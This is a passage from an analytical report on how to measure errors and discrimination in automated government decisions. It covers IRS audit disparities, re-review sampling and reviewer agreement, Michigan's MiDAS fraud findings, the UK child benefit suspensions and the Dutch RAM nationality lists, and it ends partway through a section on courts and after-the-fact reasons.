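The US tax authority, the IRS, has a much larger random sample. Every year it examines randomly chosen returns almost line by line to measure how accurately people report. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used 71,878 of these audits from 2010 to 2014 and about 148 million ordinary returns for 2014.

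The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then let each return count partly towards both groups. If *b* is the probability that the taxpayer is Black, and *Y* is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other:

estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers = sum of (*b* × *Y*) ÷ sum of *b*

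If four returns have probabilities *b* of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, and only the first is audited, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers is 0.9 ÷ 2.0 = 45%. For other taxpayers, replacing *b* with 1 − *b* gives 0.1 ÷ 2.0 = 5%.

This method tends to understate a gap, because each group's rate includes people who belong to the other. A second method fits a straight line to the audit rates at different values of *b* and subtracts the line's value at 0 from its value at 1. It overstates the gap if people with high values of *b* face more audits for other reasons, such as low income. The researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records that included self-reported race, and found that the first method did understate the gap and the second did overstate it. The true gap should therefore lie between the two estimates, which put the IRS's audit rate for Black taxpayers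 at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for others.

Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. Using the first method, Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited 3.00% of Black claimants and 1.04% of other claimants. Software that had no data on race chose most of these returns for audit, so the gap did not arise simply because officials treated identical returns differently.

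To find the cause, the researchers treated the randomly audited claimants as a small population whose errors they knew. They ranked these people by various rules, simulated auditing the top 1.45% (the real audit rate for claimants), and checked who was selected. When they ranked people by the total tax they had failed to report, the gap reversed, with audit rates of 0.74% for Black claimants and 1.63% for others. Ranking people by a model's prediction of this total from their returns also reversed the gap, so the need to predict errors in advance was not the cause.

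The result changed when they trained a model to predict only wrongly claimed credits. The model gave rates of 2.84% and 1.09%, very close to the real ones. This is partly because Black claimants more often listed a child who did not meet the credit's rules (an estimated 27% against 16%), while the claimants who hid the most business income were disproportionately not Black. A system designed to detect credit errors finds ineligible children but gives too little weight to hidden income.

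The researchers could not publish the IRS's selection method, and a different rule might produce similar rates. But other evidence supports their explanation. Public documents describe the main audit programme for these claimants as a search for people who do not qualify for credits, and the returns the IRS actually audited tended to have high predicted credit errors.

In the simulation, the returns with the largest total underreporting were short by $22,578 on average, compared with $9,595 for those with the largest credit errors. This is evidence against one possible defence of the IRS's choice, that credit errors are where the most money is. The IRS could still argue that business income costs more to audit, and the researchers expect that a switch would raise the cost of each audit.

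## Deciding a sample of cases again

The US researchers could test different selection rules because the IRS had audited a random set of tax returns. Where no such set exists, a reviewer can create one from old files through re-adjudication, which means having new people decide a random sample of the cases again. This estimates how many of a system's decisions were wrong, which a comparison between groups can't do, and it doesn't require the original model or the original official's reasons. But the new decision-makers also make mistakes, which can badly distort the estimate.

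### From a list of cases to an error rate

Suppose an agency refused 20,000 benefit applications in 2022 on the recommendation of a scoring system, and kept the applications but no reasons. The reviewer starts by defining the population, meaning the set of decisions that the result will describe. This involves deciding whether someone who applied twice counts once or twice, and whether to include refusals that the agency later withdrew. Dropping the files that nobody can find could bias the result. The Dutch benefits office scattered its papers most widely in the cases that officials worked on by hand, and if this agency did the same, the files that remain will be the easy ones.

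The reviewer then numbers the cases, has a computer pick 400 at random, and writes down the standard for judging them before anyone opens a file. Asking reviewers whether they would have refused a case is different from asking whether a reasonable official could have refused it, and the answer to either question may depend on whether they apply the law of 2022 or today's.

In a US example, the result of the re-review depended on the standard the reviewers applied. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers that the government pays to cover older and disabled people. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a re-review of denials that 15 of the largest plans had issued during one week in June 2019. Staff sampled 250 refusals to approve treatment in advance and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They found that 13% of the advance refusals concerned care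 that met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the payment refusals concerned bills that met the rules. Some plans had refused care under their own clinical criteria, which went beyond Medicare's, and a reviewer who applied the plans' criteria would have upheld those denials. Federal rules have restricted the use of such criteria since 2024.

Next, the reviewer rebuilds each file as it stood on the day of the decision. The reviewer puts later documents, and anything about what happened to the applicant afterwards, in a separate folder because knowing the outcome can bias judgment. Two people then decide each case without seeing the original result or each other's answer. Afterwards, they can open the separate folder and decide again with all the evidence. Their first answers help assess whether the refusal was reasonable, and their second whether it was correct.

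Suppose that one reviewer's first answers put 120 of the 400 refusals down as wrong, which is 30%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 samples out of 100, is:

30% ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400) = 30% ± 4.5%

Between about 5,100 and 6,900 of the 20,000 refusals would therefore be wrong by this reviewer's standard. As a percentage of refusals, the width of this range depends almost entirely on the sample size, so a sample of 400 from 200,000 refusals would give nearly the same range. The range accounts only for chance in drawing the sample, not for mistakes by the reviewer.

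### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose the second reviewer also calls 120 refusals wrong, but not all the same ones. The two reviewers agree that 72 are wrong and 232 are right, and they disagree about the other 96. They agree on 304 of the 400 cases, or 76%.

That sounds better than it is. Two people who each picked 30% of the cases blindly would both say "wrong" in 9% of cases (0.3 × 0.3) and both say "right" in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), so they would agree 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that removes this chance agreement:

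kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.76 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.43

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa measures only consistency, so two reviewers who had learned the same mistaken reading of the law could reach a kappa of 1 and both be wrong.

The reviewer also has to choose what to do with the 96 disputed cases, and the choice has a large effect on the result.

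| Rule for counting a refusal as wrong | Refusals counted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers call it wrong | 72 | 18% |
| One reviewer decides alone | 120 | 30% |
| Either reviewer calls it wrong | 168 | 42% |

The rule should be in writing before the review starts. Otherwise, an agency that wanted a low figure could pick the top row after seeing the answers, and a campaign group could pick the bottom one. A common solution is to send disputed cases to a third person, who decides without knowing which reviewer gave which answer. The two reviewers can also discuss a case until they agree, but the more senior or more stubborn one may get their way.

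### Correcting for the reviewers' own mistakes

If the reviewer knows how often the people deciding the cases make mistakes, arithmetic can remove the effect on the total. Suppose they catch 90% of the decisions that are really wrong and clear 85% of those that are really right. The decisions they call wrong are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

share called wrong = true rate × 0.90 + (1 − true rate) × (1 − 0.85)

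With a share of 30%, solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 20%

Counting cases confirms this. Out of every 100 decisions, 20 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 18 of them. They also call 12 of the 80 right decisions wrong. Of the 30 decisions they call wrong, two in five are actually right. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify which ones these are, so nobody can use it to decide an individual claim.

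The same correction turns the interval of 25.5% to 34.5% into one of 14% to 26%. Even that is too narrow, because the 90% and the 85% are themselves estimates. If the reviewers clear only 80% of sound decisions, the true rate is 14%, and if they clear 90%, it is 25%. The usual way to estimate the reviewers' accuracy is to slip in cases whose answer is already certain, perhaps from payroll records, and count their mistakes. Such cases tend to be clearer than the rest, so the reviewers will probably look more accurate than they are.

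Two reviewers with these accuracy figures who made their mistakes independently would produce exactly the pattern of agreement in the table, so fairly competent reviewers can have a kappa of 0.43. Giving the 96 disputed cases to an equally accurate third reviewer would lower the error rate to about 24%, still above the true 20%. Extra reviewers will not help if everyone who reads a file makes the same mistake because a page is missing.

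False alarms matter most when real errors are rare. If only 1% of the decisions were wrong, the same reviewers, working just as carefully, would still call about 16% of all the decisions wrong, and kappa would fall to 0.04.

Doctors have run into this problem when judging whether better care would have saved patients who died. For *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001), Hayward and Hofer had 14 trained physicians review 111 deaths in US veterans' hospitals, producing 383 reviews. In individual reviews, the physicians rated almost 23% of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable, but they often disagreed about the same patient. After allowing for that disagreement and for how ill the patients already were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that about 0.5% would have lived for three more months in good mental condition with the best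 possible care. Part of the drop comes from asking a stricter question, but relying on single opinions had clearly made preventable deaths look much more common than they were.

### Michigan's 93%

Probably the best-known error rate for an automated benefits system comes from the US state of Michigan, whose unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. Gilman (2026) explains in *Code and Consequences* that the software looked for discrepancies in claims going back six years and posted a questionnaire to the person's online account. Many of these people had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. If they did not answer within ten days, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud without an official reviewing the case. The agency could then demand up to four times the original benefit, plus interest.

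Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that a state review of some of them had found 93% to be wrong. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count as 20,965 wrong out of 22,427 reviewed. The agency then reviewed the rest, and Michigan's Talent Investment Agency reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

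| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, reviewed by the end of 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases the computer decided alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Cases an investigator also worked on | 22,589 | 44% |
| The last two groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency did not draw the first batch at random from all the cases MiDAS flagged. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the cases reviewed in 2016 as ones the computer had decided on its own. If they were all among the 40,195 computer-only findings, the agency reversed only about 74% of the rest. Applying the first batch's 93% reversal rate to all 62,784 cases would have overestimated reversals by about 14,000.

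The population of cases kept changing. In May 2017 the agency reported roughly 50,000 cases. In August it reported 62,784, plus 4,955 that appeals had settled, involving 49,910 people altogether. Some people had more than one case, so a percentage of cases can't be read as a percentage of people.

Later accounts often apply the 93% figure too broadly. An explainer by the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) on the state's $20 million settlement calls it the system's error rate. Feathers writes of a 93% error rate and of "qualified applicants" who lost their benefits in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. But the reviewers looked only at people MiDAS had accused, so their findings don't show how often the system was right to leave a claim alone or how much fraud it missed.

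The Talent Investment Agency reported that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Fraud requires intent, so they may have owed the original sum but not the penalty.

A federal appeals court, in a passage that Gilman quotes, attributed the first review to Michigan's Auditor General, but the agency itself had conducted it. This matters because an agency has a motive to uphold its own decisions, which makes such a high reversal rate more convincing. However, by 2016 the agency was also facing a class action and federal pressure, and it may have found it easier to drop doubtful cases than to defend them.

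### The UK child benefit suspensions

Michigan reviewed its cases years afterwards, but HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, which also pays child benefit, had to review its own within months. Between August and October 2025, it suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that the records showed planned departures as well as real ones, so people who cancelled a trip could appear to have emigrated. The records also covered flights but not ferries or trains, and they missed residents of Northern Ireland who flew home through the Republic of Ireland.

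HMRC suspended payments first and assessed each claimant afterwards. Because it ended up deciding every case again, there is no doubt about sampling, but the result still changed a great deal.

| Date of the figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025, as first reported | 17,048 | 1,109 | About 5,600 |
| End of December 2025, as corrected | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
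| Mid-March 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

The first row comes from Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* and is the source of the claim that HMRC had wrongly suspended 71% of the families. The March figures come from The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. An investigation by The Detail and The Guardian had prompted parliament's Treasury Committee to look into the scheme. The corrected December figures and the July figures come from a letter to the committee by HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). In the July figures, about 61% of the closed cases involved eligible families.

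Part of the change came from recording mistakes. HMRC had counted cases that it screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarises an earlier letter from Marks.

The order in which HMRC closed the cases also affected the interim figures. Families who could prove that they lived in the UK did so quickly, while staff left doubtful cases, and cases where the family had not replied, until later. In December only 8% of the closed cases had ended in a finding of ineligibility, but by February the share was 41%. An error rate calculated partway through a review therefore reflects the cases that were easiest to close.

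The same caution applies to the second round of checks, which began in March 2026. By late July, HMRC had closed only about 650 of nearly 4,100 enquiries. Marks reported that almost half of the closed cases were ineligible and compared this with 39% in the first round, but the first round's figures at a similar stage would have been badly misleading.

Even the final count depends on how HMRC decided the cases. It ended payments to claimants who never replied, and Marks had told the committee in January that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Some probably had left, but others may have missed the letter or given up on the form, which ran to 14 pages and more than 70 questions for people who had travelled to Europe. The Detail reports that about 14% of the findings of ineligibility in the scheme's 2024 pilot were later overturned on appeal.

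Other changes made it easier to pass. From late October, claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone without sending documents, and the National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. It calculated that 38% of the matches HMRC investigated were ineligible, compared with 54% in the pilot. The pilot had also used more experienced staff and travel records for one year instead of five, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the telephone calls. If HMRC had checked a few hundred cases from each group in full, it would have had the accuracy figures needed to correct for reviewer error.

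In Northern Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants (90%) were eligible, a rate very different from the average. A random sample of 400 from the whole scheme would have included about 14 of these claimants, too few for a useful estimate. A reviewer who suspects a local fault should draw extra cases from that area, then give each case from there less weight in the overall rate so that the area counts in proportion to its size.

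### Why complaints and appeals give the wrong rate

Complaints and appeals are a poor guide to how often a system errs, because people complain only if they learn of the decision, understand it and think complaining is worth the effort. They are still the obvious cases to review, because somebody has already assembled a file and explained what is wrong.

Suppose 4,000 (20%) of the 20,000 refusals in the earlier example are wrong, and 30% of the people wrongly refused complain, but only 5% of those rightly refused do. The agency receives 1,200 justified complaints and 800 unjustified ones. A reviewer who judged every complaint correctly would find that 60% were justified, three times the true error rate.

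Medicare Advantage shows why the success rate of appeals can't stand in for a random sample. KFF, a US health research organisation, reported in 2025 that patients and doctors had appealed about 12% of the plans' refusals of advance approval in 2023, and that the plans had fully or partly reversed about 82% of those. The inspector general's sample had put the share of wrongful refusals at 13%. Part of the gap may arise because the figures come from different years and an appeal can bring in documents that the plan had not seen.

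In Michigan, the success rate on appeal may instead have understated the share of fraud findings that were wrong. Most people accused by MiDAS learned of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed, according to a court ruling that Gilman cites, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud cases. Judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's appealed decisions in the year to September 2016, while the agency's own review reversed about 70% of the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The comparison is rough because the judges' figure includes other kinds of dispute, but it shows that a moderate success rate on appeal does not prove that the remaining decisions are sound.

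Complaint numbers can also stay low while a system is failing. HMRC pointed out that complaints about its child benefit checks had not risen in autumn 2025, and by April 2026 it had paid compensation to 51 people. Telephone calls gave a much better warning. Calls about the travel checks rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, growing faster than the number of open cases. Complaints can still show what kinds of fault exist, such as the missing flights through Dublin, but the reviewer then needs a random sample to find out how common each fault is.

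### When a new decision differs but the old one was reasonable

A new reviewer may reach a different result because the original official made a mistake, more evidence has arrived, or the rules have changed. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency published its reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases that staff had worked on, so auditors can distinguish some of these causes.

| Reason for reversal | Share | What it implies about the original finding |
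|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | The evidence could not show work in a particular week |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | Reasonable only if the agency had made a proper attempt to ask |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | Possibly reasonable when made |
| There was no overpayment | 5% | Wrong, because fraud required an overpayment |
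| The appeals body sent the case back | 0.5% | Unclear |

The largest group involved averaging, the same fault as in Robodebt. The agency could have found this fault at the time, so these cases don't merely reflect a change in the rules, even though the US Department of Labor disallowed averaging only afterwards. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wages, which many employers failed to do, so a reversal on this ground means only that the original finding was not proved.

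The National Audit Office counted 5,327 UK suspensions that HMRC lifted after its own payroll records showed continuing work in Britain. In the pilot, experienced staff checked these records before stopping anyone's money, but HMRC dropped this step because it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff it used in 2025. These suspensions do badly on the ex ante standard because HMRC had the information at the time and knew how to use it.

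Another 8,829 claimants were eligible but were not cleared by the payroll check. Many of them showed that they lived in the UK by sending evidence that HMRC did not have when it stopped the payments. Whether those suspensions were reasonable depends on whether HMRC should have asked the claimants first. It now gives people at least a month to answer before suspending payment. That change alone doesn't show that the old practice was unreasonable, but HMRC had known since the pilot that a booking did not prove that someone had travelled. The split between the two groups may not be exact. Tomlinson (2026) stated in *Child Benefit*, a minister's written answer to parliament, that HMRC could not completely separate people cleared by payroll records from those who had sent evidence.

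Reviewers can distinguish these causes by recording why the outcome changed in each reversal. Suppose the 120 reversals in the invented sample consist of 60 decisions that were wrong on the original file, 45 that only later documents showed to be wrong, and 15 that were reversed because the law changed. Before any correction for the reviewers' mistakes, the agency made a bad decision on the evidence it had in 15% of cases, although 30% were reversed. The 45 people whose documents came late may still be owed money, even if the official who refused them did nothing wrong. The 15 affected by the change in the law would have a claim only if the new law applies to old cases.

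## Looking for a valid ground after the decision

An agency with no record of its reasons can search the file for a ground that would have supported the decision, which is faster than deciding the case again. If nothing shows that this ground caused the decision, citing it is an after-the-fact justification.

Suppose a Bulgarian man living in the Netherlands deducted €6,000 from his taxable income for gifts to charity, had no receipts, and lost the deduction after a check. Whether he owed the extra tax depends only on the law and the receipts. Suppose also that an official had picked his tax return from a list of Bulgarians. The large deduction would still have been a good reason to check the return. A reviewer would find the deduction in the file within minutes, but it would be there whether or not the official had noticed it.

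A valid ground is therefore enough to show that the result was correct. It can't show that the man was treated equally, because that depends on why the official picked him rather than other people with the same deduction. It is also weak evidence that the official acted reasonably, because the official can't have weighed a fact they never looked at.

The Dutch Supreme Court ruled on 10 December 2021 that the tax administration can lose the right to correct a tax return, even when the correction is right, if it selected the return using a criterion that violated a fundamental right, such as the ban on discrimination by origin. Under this ruling, the man in the example might keep his deduction.

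### RAM and its missing logs

From 1998 to 2018 the Dutch tax administration used a data warehouse called RAM (Risico Analyse Model, or risk analysis model). In its later years RAM combined data on nearly every taxpayer from 69 sources, including records of benefits, property, cars, nationality and tax offences. Staff entered search criteria on an Excel screen and got back a spreadsheet of matching people, which they could email to colleagues or, until the last years, copy to a USB stick. The administration switched RAM off on 24 May 2018, the day before the EU's new data protection law took effect.

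For *Rapport onderzoek Risico Analyse Model (RAM) bij Belastingdienst, Dienst Toeslagen en Douane* (2025), the accountancy firm KPMG investigated the system and found 1,170 different RAM spreadsheets still on network drives. Of these, 369 contained nationality data, and in 14 the user had selected people by nationality. Staff had made about 78,000 spreadsheets in 2014, 2016 and 2017 alone, so the drives held only a small fraction of the total.

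RAM had logged selections automatically since 2012, but only two fragments of the logs remained. One gave the number of searches per user in 2017. The other listed the reasons users had entered in January and February 2018. All 2,494 requests in it have a reason, but 1,744 name no project. The files on individual taxpayers did not consistently record whether data from RAM had led to a check.

KPMG therefore could not find out whom staff had selected or what happened to those people afterwards, and it concluded that nobody could determine whether the system had harmed them. A full inquiry would have to review every audit, correction and fine from 20 years, and KPMG could not find a workable way to do that.

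### The search for tax grounds

The state secretary for finance wanted an answer anyway, so the tax administration (Belastingdienst) borrowed a method from an earlier scheme that compensated people whose returns it had wrongly selected for checks. It published the results in its *Eindrapportage onderzoek* (2026).

For each of the 57,304 people on the 14 nationality lists, staff looked up the income tax returns for the year of the list, the year before and the year after. They kept only the cases in which the administration had changed the tax to the person's disadvantage. There were 3,777 of these, according to Auditdienst Rijk's *RAM-analyse Belastingdienst* (2026), the government auditors' examination of the work. The tax administration's own total is 3,751, but its subtotals of 3,377 corrections and 400 later reassessments add up to 3,777. The administration probably reached the lower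 total by counting returns with both changes only once.

An automated search then checked each return for a "fiscal ground", an objective tax reason for picking it. This could be a deduction above a threshold, a figure that conflicted with the administration's own data, or a link to a wider case, such as an adviser who had claimed unsupported deductions for many clients. The search found no ground for 33 returns. An employee examined each of these by hand, and a second employee checked the result.

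| Stage | Nationality lists | Sample from postcode lists |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined | 3,777 | 430 |
| Ground found by the automated search | 3,744 | 425 |
| Ground found by hand | 20 | 5 |
| No ground found | 13 | 0 |

The administration subtracted eight of the 13 returns because they had already appeared in the earlier compensation inquiry, which left five and raised the share of returns with a ground from 99.7% to 99.9%. Subtracting them makes sense if the aim is to avoid compensating someone twice. But the earlier inquiry had found no tax ground for those eight returns either, so 13 is the better number for judging how often the search failed.

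### Counting the postcode lists

The administration also examined lists that staff had selected by postcode, because a postcode can stand in for origin. KPMG counted 35 such lists, but it had looked only at the two most common data fields that contain postcodes. On the privacy regulator's advice, the administration added ten more fields, which brought the number to 61, the same number Auditdienst Rijk counted. Ten of these lists contained no data on identifiable people, leaving 51.

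Six of the 51 came from a search for everyone in one postcode area, usually a street or one side of it, and the administration examined all six further. It left out another five, which were searches for a single address, reasoning that an official who looks up one address must have had a specific reason. In the other 40 cases, a user had put together a file elsewhere and uploaded it to RAM to add more data. Nobody could establish how those files had come about.

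The administration selected 14 of these 40 lists that showed signs of possible indirect discrimination. Two covered areas with low socio-economic scores. The other 12 contained relatively many people without Dutch nationality and had an above-average rate of corrections. One list from May 2013, for example, had a rate of 9.0%, compared with 5.1% nationally. The resulting 20 lists covered 161,114 people and nearly 14,000 changed returns, so the administration drew a sample. It found a ground for every case it assessed.

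The check on nationality could not have flagged 21 of the 26 uploaded lists that the administration set aside, because the Belastingdienst gives no nationality figures for them. One of those 21 lists covers 539,384 people.

### Objections from the auditors and regulators

Auditdienst Rijk found that the administration had followed the steps of its plan and that the results were traceable, but it criticised how staff had chosen the criteria for the manual stage. The criteria came from old work manuals that were never formally adopted, and nobody could now establish exactly how officials had applied them. Staff had no manual for 2012 returns, so they used the one for 2013. They also applied some criteria to years whose manuals did not include them, and asked employees to suggest further grounds.

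These shortcuts matter when asking whether a ground caused the selection, because a rule for 2013 returns can't have led an official to pick a 2012 return unless officials were already using it. But they have little effect on the total. Even if none of the grounds that staff found by hand counted, only 33 of the 3,777 cases (0.9%) would lack a valid ground.

The auditors also found that two departments had used different definitions of a harmful change, and that a rerun had removed eight returns and added four. The administration replied that it had only clarified its instructions and that the rerun had corrected a few mistakes. The auditors did not assess whether the grounds were convincing, so their report does not confirm the figure of nearly 100%.

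The Dutch privacy regulator objected to the inquiry's design because it covered less than 0.25% of all RAM selections and could not be representative. The Dutch Ministry of Finance included this response in its letter to parliament of 27 January 2026. Some of the missing lists may have been worse than those the inquiry examined. Staff had described projects that selected people with Chinese, Turkish and Italian nationality, but nobody has found those spreadsheets. By the time of the letter, a wider search had found about 5,900 more spreadsheets, which the administration had not yet examined.

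The regulator also thought the administration's view of discrimination was too narrow, because the administration had looked only for financial harm. Putting people on a list or asking them extra questions because of their origin is discrimination even if they lose no money, unless there is an objective justification. The administration had found explanations for the lists but had not tested whether those explanations justified the lists.

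Some of those explanations are plausible. All ten lists of Bulgarians date from 14 May 2013, the day parliament debated benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang. The two lists of Romanians came from a police investigation into a gang that used cars. The last two lists are of Afghans and Albanians, the first two nationalities in the alphabet, which supports their author's account that they were a software test. But the largest Bulgarian list covers 43,873 people, far more than a gang would have. In its own legal analysis, the administration accepts that fraud by some Bulgarians does not make all Bulgarians a higher risk, and that officials must write down their justification for using nationality before they use it. The inquiry found no such document.

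The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights was less critical. It was positive about the approach within the inquiry's limited scope, but gave no opinion on the results. It also thought RAM as a whole had created many risks of discrimination.

### The ministry's defence

The Dutch Ministry of Finance replied that it had promised parliament this inquiry because it was feasible, since tax files are well organised and the records of RAM's use are not. In a second letter, of 18 May 2026, it added that financial harm is the kind it can repair. It said that a letter with questions is a normal part of tax supervision and often has little impact if no correction follows. The ministry saw no reason for compensation, although it acknowledged that it could not rule out that someone's fundamental rights had been violated.

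The inquiry covered only changed returns, so it left out about 54,000 of the 57,304 people on the nationality lists. Some of them may have filled in everything correctly and been checked because of their nationality. They would be the clearest victims of a discriminatory selection.

In its own comparison, the benefits office found that people on the Bulgarian lists had more often had a benefit stopped or set to nil, or been placed on a watch list, than benefit recipients in general. The office saw the anti-fraud measures of the period as a possible explanation and closed its inquiry. Those measures may well explain the difference, but some were a response to the Bulgarian fraud, so this does not rule out that nationality played a part.

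### Why finding a ground changes so little

The ministry mainly argued that if the lists had affected many people's tax, the search would have found large numbers of unexplained selections. That is true only if discriminatory selections usually lack a tax ground. This is doubtful because the search covered only cases in which the administration had changed the tax, and a return with an error generally contains something worth checking. The 400 reassessments almost necessarily had a ground, since Dutch law allows reassessment only if some fact suggests that the person paid too little.

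Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that nationality led to the check of a particular return. Suppose also that the search finds a ground in 99.9% of proper selections and 99% of discriminatory ones. Out of 10,000 such returns, 2,000 are discriminatory selections, of which 1,980 have a ground. Of the 8,000 proper ones, 7,992 have a ground. If the search finds a ground, the chance that nationality led to the check is:

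1,980 ÷ (1,980 + 7,992) = 19.9%

A reviewer who finds a ground has learned almost nothing. If the search finds no ground, the chance rises to 20 ÷ (20 + 8), or 71%. The 13 unexplained returns therefore deserve more attention than the thousands of explained ones. The ministry suggested that incorrect or incomplete records might account for them, but someone would have to investigate each return to find out.

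The total number of unexplained returns is more informative than any single file, but interpreting it requires knowing how often discriminatory selections lack a valid ground.

| Assumption | Expected cases without a ground, out of 3,777 |
|---|---|
| No selections were discriminatory | About 4 |
| A fifth were, and 1% of those lack a ground | About 11 |
| A fifth were, and 11% of those lack a ground | About 86 |

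The first two rows use the invented percentages from the example. The 11% comes from the earlier compensation inquiry, which found that the administration had wrongly selected 2,079 of 18,917 people. If the 11% rate applied to the RAM lists, the 13 actual cases would be strong evidence that few selections were discriminatory. At a 1% rate, 13 would be about the number expected if a fifth of the selections were discriminatory.

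The earlier inquiry at least shows that the method can find selections without a valid ground. But it concerned returns that particular search queries had selected because of medical costs or gifts. An official with a list of Bulgarians might instead have picked those with large deductions, and then nearly every discriminatory selection would also have a valid ground.

The ministry's best evidence is a ground recorded at the time rather than reconstructed years later. The administration's standard software checks every income tax return and records a code when it flags one for staff. According to the Belastingdienst, most of the returns it examined had at least one of these flags, so they would probably have reached an official without any RAM list. But if officials had time for only some of the flagged returns, nationality could still have influenced which ones they chose.

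### Controls that would help

The simplest control is to run the same search on changed returns from people who were not on any known RAM list, matched by year and type of income. If the search found a ground in 99.7% of those cases too, the result for the nationality lists would be typical of changed returns in general. If it found no ground in only one case in 10,000, the 13 failures would be a warning sign. Some people in the control group would have been on lists that no longer exist, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller.

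A more powerful test starts from the ground rather than the correction, and compares how often officials checked people on and off a list who had the same ground. Suppose 1,000 people on the list and 10,000 others claimed gifts above the threshold. Officials checked 300 of the people on the list (30%) and 1,000 of the others (10%). All 1,300 checks have a valid ground, so a search for one would always succeed. But at the ordinary rate of 10%, officials would have checked only 100 people on the list, so 200 of the 300 checks were extra. This comparison has to include checks that led to no correction, so it also has to include the letters with questions that the administration decided not to examine.

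There may be another opportunity to do this. In May 2026 the Dutch Ministry of Finance extended the search for spreadsheets to the benefits office and the datakluis, the tax administration's closed store of old files, and promised results in the autumn. It was also willing to re-examine the postcode lists if it decided to study newly found lists differently.

### How courts treat later reasons

Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts have had to judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency relied on, rather than on a justification supplied later. In that case, the federal securities regulator had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during its reorganisation, basing its order on principles from earlier court rulings. The Supreme Court found that those rulings did not support the order, and refused to uphold it on other grounds the regulator might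 have used. The regulator then decided the case again, reached the same result for new reasons, and won in the Supreme Court in 1947.

*Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) is closer to the problem of missing reasons. The law allowed a motorway through a public park only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, but the US transport secretary approved one through a park in Memphis without making formal findings. The government defended the decision with statements it had prepared for the lawsuit, but the Supreme Court held that these were an inadequate basis for review. It ordered a new review based on the material the secretary had when he made the decision. Courts normally avoid questioning officials about their thinking, and where findings exist, a challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith before a court will allow it. Where there are no findings, the Court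 held, questioning the officials may be the only way to review the decision effectively.

*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned the government's attempt to end DACA, a programme that protects from deportation some people who came to the US as children. The department's reason in 2017 was that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court refused to consider the new reasons because the secretary had not made a new decision. An agency may explain its original reasons more fully, or it may decide again and give new ones, but it may not attach new reasons to an old decision. Justice Kavanaugh disagreed, arguing that the ban on new reasons should apply to lawyers' arguments in court and not to a later explanation by the agency's head.

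The leading English case is *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995). The council had decided that a man was intentionally homeless, which limited its duty to house him, and the law required it to give reasons. In court, a housing officer gave different reasons from those in the council's letter. The Court of Appeal held that later evidence may clarify the original reasons but not replace them. In exceptional cases it may also correct or add to them, for example if someone left out a word by mistake. Since 2015, English courts must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error, so they can leave a decision in place even if its reasons were bad.

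### Whether to accept a later reason

The main argument for accepting later reasons is that rejecting them can delay a decision without changing it. In *Chenery*, the regulator reached the same result the second time, after four more years of litigation. If the tax is clearly due, cancelling the correction because nobody recorded why an official opened the file gives the taxpayer a windfall at other taxpayers' expense. Officials also often have good reasons they don't write down, so a later explanation can be true. If an agency had to produce a record from the time, it would lose every old case whose record had gone missing, including those it had handled properly.

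On the other side, an agency that can choose its reason after a complaint will nearly always find one. Suppose a file can be tested against 20 possible grounds, each of which applies to 10% of returns, independently of the others. The share of returns with at least one ground is then:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

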